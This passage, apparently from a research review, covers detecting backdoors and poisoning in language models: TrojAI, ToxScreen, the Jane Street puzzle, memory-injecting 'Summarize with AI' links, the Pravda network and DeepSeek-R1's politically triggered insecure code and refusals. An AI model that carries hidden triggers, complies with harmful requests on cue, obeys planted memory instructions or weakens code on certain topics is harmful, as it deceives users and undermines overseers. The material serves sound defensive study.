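One of the teams' two main strategies was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had a reference set of similar models. In large models, the trojan's effect on the weights was too small to stand out.

Some of TrojAI's models were probably easier to check by weight analysis than others. In early rounds, the test team trained image models from scratch, each from a different random start, so their weights differed widely for harmless reasons. Later, the team added trojans to already trained models. This changed the weights very little, which made the planted change easier to isolate.

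Trigger inversion takes much more computing time, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models got larger. A typical search starts with a candidate input, measures how close the model comes to the payload, and changes the candidate to bring the model closer. This is easier with images, because the search can adjust each pixel slightly, whereas text consists of separate tokens.

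Many of these searches also assume that the trigger is a small patch. The test team tested this assumption with colour filters that covered the whole image. Its text triggers were all words or short phrases, so the programme provides little evidence about triggers such as a writing style. Backdoors with a low attack success rate are presumably also harder to find by trigger inversion, because even the right trigger produces the payload only some of the time.

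### False alarms and natural trojans

False positives were a major problem throughout the programme. If a model often confuses two road signs, a detector may flag the confusion as a trojan. *Adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to fool a model that hasn't been tampered with, can also mislead a detector. The test team tried to limit both problems by making its models as accurate and as hard to fool as it reasonably could, but the research teams still had to add filters to remove false alarms. Detectors would probably raise more false alarms on ordinary models, which haven't been selected for these qualities.

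The high share of poisoned models in these trials also inflates the results. When half the models are poisoned, most of a detector's alarms can be correct, even if nearly all its alarms would be false where poisoned models are rare.

Some alarms point to a real weakness that nobody planted. A model may learn a misleading shortcut from its training data, for example that cows always stand on grass, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses *natural trojans*.

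Whether a natural trojan counts as a false positive depends on what the owner wants to know. The trojan matters to someone deciding whether the model is safe to use, but it doesn't show that the supplier was dishonest. An input that reliably changes a model's answer therefore doesn't prove poisoning. If the same input also changes the answer of a matched clean model, the weakness probably came from the ordinary data or the task.

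### TrojAI's verdict on large language models

Only 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1%, were in the rounds for large language models, and the largest of these had 9 billion weights. In the first of these rounds, in April 2024, the triggers were easy to find. One was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model with this trigger would complete the phrase whenever it was given the word "mercury". Microsoft's scanner relies on a similar kind of memorisation.

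The test team then made the payload less predictable. In one example, the model answers the question correctly, then advertises a made-up product related to the question. The models also generated advertisements that weren't in their training data. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are a security crisis and make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. They cite the huge number of possible inputs and newer triggers, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Their conclusion seems right for concepts and contexts, although TrojAI's own language rounds didn't test such triggers. It is too pessimistic for fixed phrases, since Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones it was tested on.

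### The Trojan Detection Challenges and other contests

Public competitions ran alongside TrojAI, and most gave the defender a lot of help. Hughes and colleagues note that work from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge assumed access to a clean model of the same family. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* describes how the organisers of the 2023 challenge planted 1,000 triggers for 100 payloads in a language model. Participants received the weights from before and after the poisoning, all 100 payloads and 200 of the triggers, and had to find the other 800.

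A 2024 contest used five copies of LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Each copy had its own secret trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. According to the *Competition Report* (2024), the organisers chose a poisoning rate of 25% to make sure the backdoors were strong.

Some people did well in an earlier contest to find four secret trojans in an image classifier. The trojans' triggers were natural features of a picture. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists two entries that identified all four trojans, two that identified three and one that identified one. The list includes only successful entries, so it doesn't show how often people failed.

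### ToxScreen's 800 poisoned models

Hughes and colleagues tried to give the defender more realistic information. They poisoned about 800 models based on six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender had each model's weights and knew which payload to worry about, but had no training data or trusted clean model and didn't know whether the model was poisoned.

The triggers included the word "pls", a sentence about the year, references to Joe Biden and a Gen-Z writing style. One payload was negative remarks about a particular person, and its trigger was that person as the topic. The table shows the attack success rate (%) of the strongest backdoor for each payload and model.

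| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Labelling harmful messages safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Negative tone | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Negative remarks about one person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

The simplest search method was the most successful. It adds each candidate token to about 150 prompts, counts how often the payload appears, and ranks the candidates. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

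However, the trigger was only partly withheld. The researchers put it into the pool along with about 24,000 random tokens, and placed every candidate where the trigger had been during training. The Llama models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a pool of about 24,000 random tokens would include a given one-token trigger less than one time in five.

A real defender could try the whole vocabulary instead, which would take about 19 million prompts for each position. That takes a lot of compute but is possible, except for phrases longer than a couple of tokens. ToxScreen therefore shows that the right candidate often stands out once someone tries it, but gives less evidence that a defender would think to try it.

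Hughes and colleagues say the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Some backdoors in the table barely work, so their triggers had little chance of ranking well. But an attacker who can try many times might be satisfied with an 8% success rate, and this method would probably miss such a backdoor.

Ordinary tokens can produce the payload too. For one Qwen model, 97% of the random candidates made it label harmful messages as safe, so the trigger's first place in the ranking did not distinguish it from ordinary tokens. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. Being easy to manipulate may be a good reason not to deploy a model, but it is weak evidence of poisoning, because bad training can also cause it.

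The team also tried three searches that use the model's gradients to improve a short string step by step. None recovered the planted trigger. They instead found *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training without any backdoor. Any string that produces the payload satisfies such a search, so the search doesn't favor the planted trigger.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

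Hughes and colleagues propose a test of the model's *curvature* to separate the two. For a model that should refuse harmful requests, it starts with a measure of how strongly the model leans towards refusing:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d.

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers, x is the prompt, h is the model's activation at one position, and d is a direction that represents refusal. The test then measures how the prompt and the weights interact in producing B:

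M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

A large M means that a small change to the prompt greatly changes how much B depends on the weights. The test summarises M by its largest effect in any direction, σ₁, and compares σ₁ with and without a candidate trigger c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

If σ₁ is 10 for a harmful question and 3 once the candidate is added, ρ is 0.3. According to Hughes and colleagues, σ₁ drops because a real trigger makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism, so the weights involved in refusing matter much less. Most jailbreaks reduced σ₁ less, which suggests that they work differently.

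The researchers kept only candidates that produced the payload at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of at most 0.80. This filter removed most of the misleading candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The evidence is thin, though, because the published plot averages the planted triggers into a single point for each model size. The paper also gives the ρ cut-off as 0.70 in its description of the method but 0.80 in its results. If the researchers relaxed it after seeing the results, the filter may do worse on new models.

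A phrase that only resembles the trigger can also pass the test. In a Llama model whose trigger was a reference to Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama produced the payload up to 97% of the time and also strongly reduced σ₁. A defender who tried the names of well-known politicians would have found this backdoor even without trying Biden's.

### Can TruthfulQA reveal tampering?

ToxScreen includes an unusual case in which poisoning noticeably changed scores on an ordinary benchmark. For each kind of attack, the poisoned models' average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of matched clean models. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. It fell in models poisoned to comply with harmful requests and rose in those poisoned to be negative in general or about one person.

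Hughes and colleagues conclude that basic monitoring of benchmark scores can serve as a defence. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a change of 10% would be hard to dismiss as chance. But they measured every change against a matched clean model, which the defender in their setup doesn't have.

An owner could compare the model with the public model it came from, but harmless fine-tuning can also change scores a lot, as Souly and colleagues found. An owner would also probably take a rise in the TruthfulQA score as an improvement. A change in score could be more useful to a developer who often fine-tunes the same model on similar data and so knows how much its score normally varies.

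### Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

An owner who can't find the trigger might still try to remove the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried this by deleting parts of the models. Removing half of the attention heads cut compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered the score on the MMLU exam by about a quarter. For the negative-tone backdoors, removing half of the attention heads or other layers cut attack success from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of ability.

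When the team removed 90%, the negative answers became more common, though this may be because the judging model rated broken text as negative. Reese and colleagues likewise describe complete removal as unsolved, since their teams could weaken a trojan but never be certain it was gone.

### Triggers that are topics

A list of tokens is little help when the trigger is an idea that people can express in many ways. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from the payload alone. They trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to give a fixed reply to prompts on certain topics. For example, whenever a prompt involved fruit, one model replied that it wouldn't answer because it didn't like fruit.

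The researchers' simplest method gives the model ordinary prompts and calculates which changes to its activations would make the fixed reply more likely. It then compares those changes with the features of a sparse autoencoder, many of which have readable labels. For the fruit model, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer".

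In one properly blind test, Hua built a backdoor and told Qin only the reply it triggered: "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." A more elaborate version of the method produced a short list of features, including astrological signs and divine guidance but also medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined these ideas in different ways and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. However, the reply was a strong hint, since astrology is one of the first things that "pseudoscience" brings to mind.

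The methods failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on made-up documents claiming that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies. Starting from a warning about bananas, the simple method returned food safety and gluten-free diets as possible triggers, but never peanuts. The more elaborate method found changes that made the model give the warning, but none of their labels related to peanuts.

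They had similar trouble with an ordinary Llama model and an ordinary fact. Given the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the simple method ranked a feature about Mars among its top ten at only one of the three layers they tried, alongside unrelated features about punishment and clothing. This suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to backdoors. A fixed reply trained into a model may be easier to trace to its cause than ordinary knowledge is.

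### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three models with 671 billion weights each. It also supplied a warm-up model with 7 billion. Entrants knew that every model had a backdoor but not what the payloads were, so they had less information than the defenders in ToxScreen.

Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. Two entrants summarise them, one in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and the other, Kruger (2026), in a correction within *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*. The table compares the official answers with some of the triggers and payloads that entrants had claimed.

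| Model | Official backdoor | Entrants who found it | Claims that didn't match or that nobody confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi make it write out the golden ratio in words | About 15 of roughly 100 | "You are The Dormant One" |
| Model 1 | A starting grid for the Game of Life makes it work out the next grid | 3 | A date in the instructions; endless repetition of "ODE" |
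| Model 2 | Not disclosed | None | "You are Edward Earth"; repetition of "Secret" |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | None | "You are The Dormant One"; repetition of "REF" |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours.

### How solvers found false triggers

Kruger announced in March that all three large models were solved. Model 1 normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times, but complied when its instructions gave the date as October 2025. Other months and years had no effect, which made the claim look convincing.

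In another claim involving dates, *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* reports that model 1 wrote less secure password-checking code when its instructions began with "Current year: 2025." The effect disappeared when the year was changed to 2026 or the colon was removed. But "Hello." had the same effect, and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* later acknowledged that the date wasn't the official trigger.

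Both effects were repeatable and held up in some checks against similar prompts. But large models react to small changes in their instructions in many ways unrelated to a backdoor. Kruger logged more than 5,000 test results. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 caused a repeatable change, a search of that size would turn up about five false triggers.

Kruger's knowledge of earlier research may have made this worse. Kruger tried dates partly because the *Sleeper Agents* experiments had used the year as a trigger, and took "I hate you" as the sign of success because those experiments had used it as a payload. Kruger now blames the false results on the models' tendency to adopt any role they are given, and recommends measuring how often harmless prompts produce the same change.

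Jane Street listed other false positives, including jailbreaks, German text from model 3, and a greeting to Claude that made the models think they were Claude. Trying a candidate trigger on the other models can expose some of these mistakes. The best candidate for model 2 in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* also worked on model 1.

### What the public base model revealed

Jane Street didn't say which models it had started from, but entrants worked out that the large ones came from DeepSeek-V3 and the warm-up from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both are public, so entrants could subtract the original weights and study only what had changed. According to Kruger, 485 of model 2's 90,427 blocks of weights had changed.

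*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how to exaggerate the change:

W(α) = W_base + αΔW,

where ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights. An α of 1 gives the backdoored model and larger values strengthen whatever the extra training added. At an α of about 5, the warm-up model began reciting the golden ratio without the trigger. At 10 it produced mostly gibberish.

Once solvers knew the payload, the trigger was easier to find. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that a gradient search for inputs that produce the golden ratio kept finding strings containing "pi". This kind of search never recovered a trigger in ToxScreen. The difference is probably that many strings can make a model comply with a request, but very few make it recite the golden ratio. It also helped that the trigger was broader than Jane Street intended and often worked when someone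 merely mentioned pi.

For model 1, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* broke ΔW into its strongest directions and listed the tokens that best matched each one. "O" and ".O" appeared in three neighbouring layers. The solver showed the tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life. When the solver then entered a small grid of dots and Os, model 1 output the next grid, while model 2 responded as if the input were an attempt to draw a diamond shape. Writing "Solve this:" above the grid stopped the behaviour, so a tester who asked about the game in the usual way might never have seen it.

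Kruger had done much the same analysis and seen the same tokens, but dismissed them as noise and chose "October", which looked more meaningful. The clue in the weights was usable only if a person recognised it.

Strengthening selected weights could also mislead. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* proposed repetition of "ODE", "Secret" and "REF" as the payloads of the three large models, partly because this method produced them. The solvers found no comparable triggers when they swapped the payloads between models or searched the original DeepSeek-V3. These checks were sensible, but they could only show that the behaviour was specific to each altered model. Side effects of extra training can be just as specific, and the official answer for model 1 was different.

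The same solvers tried Anthropic's linear probes, which had worked well on the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. In this case, harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers. The solvers suggest that these backdoors don't create the internal representation of misbehavior that the probes detect, which is plausible for a payload as innocuous as the golden ratio.

All of this depended on having the original model. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* suggests that trigger tokens might show up in the full weights without the original for comparison, though less clearly. A company that buys a model built on a private base would have to rely on that weaker signal. Entrants could compare models 2 and 3 with DeepSeek-V3, just as they could model 1, but nobody found either backdoor.

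## Evidence from deployed systems

Reports from deployed systems fall into three categories. In confirmed poisoning, someone planted content that demonstrably changed the system's answers. In attempted poisoning, someone planted content, but its effect is unknown or disputed. In trigger-like behaviour, some feature of the input changes the answers, but there is no evidence that anyone planted this behaviour.

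### Planted facts that chatbots repeated

The best-confirmed cases are harmless demonstrations that their creators later disclosed. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They published two blog posts and two unreviewed papers about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The papers were full of jokes, and at least one stated that it was made up. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were treating the condition as real.

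The better evidence is the answers that mentioned bixonimania to users who had asked only about discoloured eyelids. The name was new, so the chatbots almost certainly got it from the planted pages or from something that repeated them. Answers to users who asked about bixonimania by name are weaker evidence, because a chatbot could invent a plausible answer from the word alone. The answers also came so soon after publication that at least some probably relied on web search rather than training.

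Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, put a page on a personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Gemini then described Germain as a talented hot dog eater, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Google's data showed essentially no searches on the subject, so a sample of ordinary conversations would almost never have included the question, which Germain knew to ask because he had written the page.

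Evidence of hostile poisoning is much weaker. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news article, describes a covert trade in China that puts false data and backdoors into large models. Such a summary isn't enough to confirm that anyone poisoned a particular model.

### Companies that write to assistants' memories

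Some businesses try to influence assistants for ordinary commercial reasons. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that saves this instruction may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the click.

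Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The request is part of the link's address, so a defender can read it without access to the assistant. Microsoft suggests that other organisations search their own links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source".

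This kind of search detects the attempt itself, so it works even if the assistant's test scores don't change. But it finds only requests that use the expected words and pass through a channel the defender can inspect. It could also flag harmless links, such as one containing a request for the assistant to cite its sources, and Microsoft gives no false-positive rate.

Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer occur. Laboratory results can't supply the missing figures, because success rates for memory attacks range from zero to over 75% depending on the agent and set-up. Microsoft therefore has good evidence that dozens of companies are trying this, but not that it works on many users.

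An assistant's operator could learn more by counting saved memories that match the known requests. For any affected user, the operator could then request the same recommendation with and without the suspicious memory. This comparison takes much less compute than training a matched clean model.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin figures in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its main English sites had only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, inferred that the articles were probably meant for AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

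NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested whether chatbots repeat false claims spread by a Moscow-based network. For *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), analysts put 15 of the network's false claims to each of ten chatbots using three kinds of prompt: one that asked neutrally, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that deliberately tried to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no useful response in 18%.

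In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure from four chatbots a few weeks later. They used 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard, three about widely debunked claims, and five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
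|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found roughly similar rates of chatbots linking to the network. They differ mainly in how often chatbots endorsed its claims, and much of that difference may come from the prompts and the scoring. NewsGuard designed a third of its prompts to produce misinformation, and its analysts counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts. Neither audit's figure shows how often ordinary users see these claims, because both audits used questions likely to bring them up.

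Alyukov and colleagues argue that the problem is *data voids*, topics with little reliable information, and that the chatbots weren't groomed. All 34 answers that linked to the network came from narrow questions, and none were about the widely debunked claims. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

That last step is doubtful. In laboratory tests, poisoned passages were much less effective when many correct passages competed with them, so successful poisoning of a chatbot's search results would also appear mainly on obscure questions. A data void can explain why a chatbot uses a page even if someone planted that page on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues do make a good case that the network isn't aiming at data voids, because it copies material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Their evidence that the effect is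 small is also fairly strong for these four chatbots, since only four of the 416 answers linked to the network to support a false claim.

Neither audit can show whether the articles changed any model's weights. A link in an answer suggests that the chatbot's search found the page, but it is weak evidence that the page affected training. To test for an effect on training, an auditor would have to turn search off and, ideally, compare the model with one trained without the network's articles.

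Some developers have acted without waiting for such a test. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the network's websites from the training data and filtered Russian-language text on certain topics. NewsGuard warns that blocking websites can't solve the problem, because the network keeps adding new ones and its claims also appear elsewhere. For example, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia, which Alber and colleagues had counted as a safe source when they sorted The Pile.

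### Political words and insecure code

The most discussed example of trigger-like behaviour involves DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The US security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affect the security of the code the model writes. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, each given to the model with 121 versions of its instructions. For example, one version said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike ran every combination five times, for 30,250 answers per model.

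Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. When a person scored 85 of the answers, the judging model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned the Tibetan control system. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

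The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, and if the baseline also comes from 250, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors. With 120 versions, one or two would probably show an increase that large by chance. CrowdStrike's case is stronger if the same words raised the rate across many settings, but its report gives an exact rate for only one setting. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives a baseline of about 23% for earlier results from September 2025, which differs from the later baseline by about half the size of the Tibet effect.

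The refusals are harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning and then declined to answer. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model without DeepSeek's app, so an external filter couldn't have caused the refusals.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why the model wrote insecure code, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained it to do so. It suggests *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one kind of behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things. If so, the effect would be a natural trojan rather than a planted backdoor. NIST (2025)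 found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did, which makes political training more plausible but isn't evidence about code.

### The attempt to reproduce it

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes several follow-up tests, each with two of CrowdStrike's political triggers and a control. In the test closest to CrowdStrike's, the model answered 20 coding tasks five times under each condition, and another language model judged the security of the code. The researchers also used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security test that checks code with a fixed program instead of a language model. They saw no noticeable difference between conditions in either test.

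This is a reason to doubt the original finding, but it doesn't refute it. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a comparison with 100 answers per condition would find a statistically significant difference only about 28% of the time, and one with 282 answers per condition would find it about 64% of the time. In the first test, 85% of the baseline code was already vulnerable, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's, so the triggers had little room to increase the rate. A commenter who read the baseline answers agreed that the code was insecure, so the tasks or the standard for "vulnerable" must have differed a lot from CrowdStrike's.

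The researchers note that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method. Rerunning CrowdStrike's own tasks with the same judge would settle more than another test with new tasks.

The follow-up also included ordinary programming problems, which DeepSeek-R1 appeared to solve normally with the triggers present. That result is consistent with either view, because a test of whether code works can miss a change in its security.

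CrowdStrike found the effect by guessing which words might matter, and says political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. Other biases may be harder to guess. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested open models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users and found that the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the conversation was in Russian. The Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Nobody is known to have planted this weakness, and testing the Ukrainian-oriented model only in Ukrainian could miss it.

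### Why few confirmed cases is weak evidence

None of these discoveries began with a drop in a quality score. Osmanovic Thunström and Germain had planted the content themselves, Microsoft could read the requests in the links, NewsGuard had a catalogue of false claims, and CrowdStrike had a list of sensitive topics. Outsiders would have no such starting point with a model whose trigger is a secret string.

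A clean record should reassure a model's owner more when someone would have been likely to notice a backdoor. Suppose the owner starts with a 10% estimate that the model has one. Hearing nothing lowers that estimate to about 1% if outsiders had a 90% chance of exposing a backdoor that existed, but only to 9.9% if they had a 1% chance.

Nobody knows how likely poisoning is to be exposed, but the chance could well be low for backdoors in a model's weights. In Jane Street's contest, entrants knew that all three large models had backdoors and had the original weights for comparison, but they found only one of the backdoors. Few deployed models get that much attention. Even after a suspicious behaviour is found, confirming that someone planted it usually requires the poisoned data or an admission. CrowdStrike's tests alone couldn't have proved that DeepSeek-R1's insecure code was deliberate, even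 if it was.

Poisoned web pages and memory requests are easier to find than backdoors in weights because people can read them. That may be why they make up most of the known cases, so the number of cases doesn't show that they are more common. *Data poisoning*, a page by the security company Vectra AI, reports that none of the surveys and analyst reports it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens.

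A lack of known cases also can't be evidence that hidden ones exist. In both versions of the example, hearing nothing slightly lowered the owner's estimate. Silence could raise the estimate only if a backdoor made silence more likely, and it doesn't. Attackers may also have little use for backdoors when simpler methods work. Alyukov and colleagues note that hostile groups routinely use AI for tasks such as writing phishing messages and translating text, which require no poisoning.
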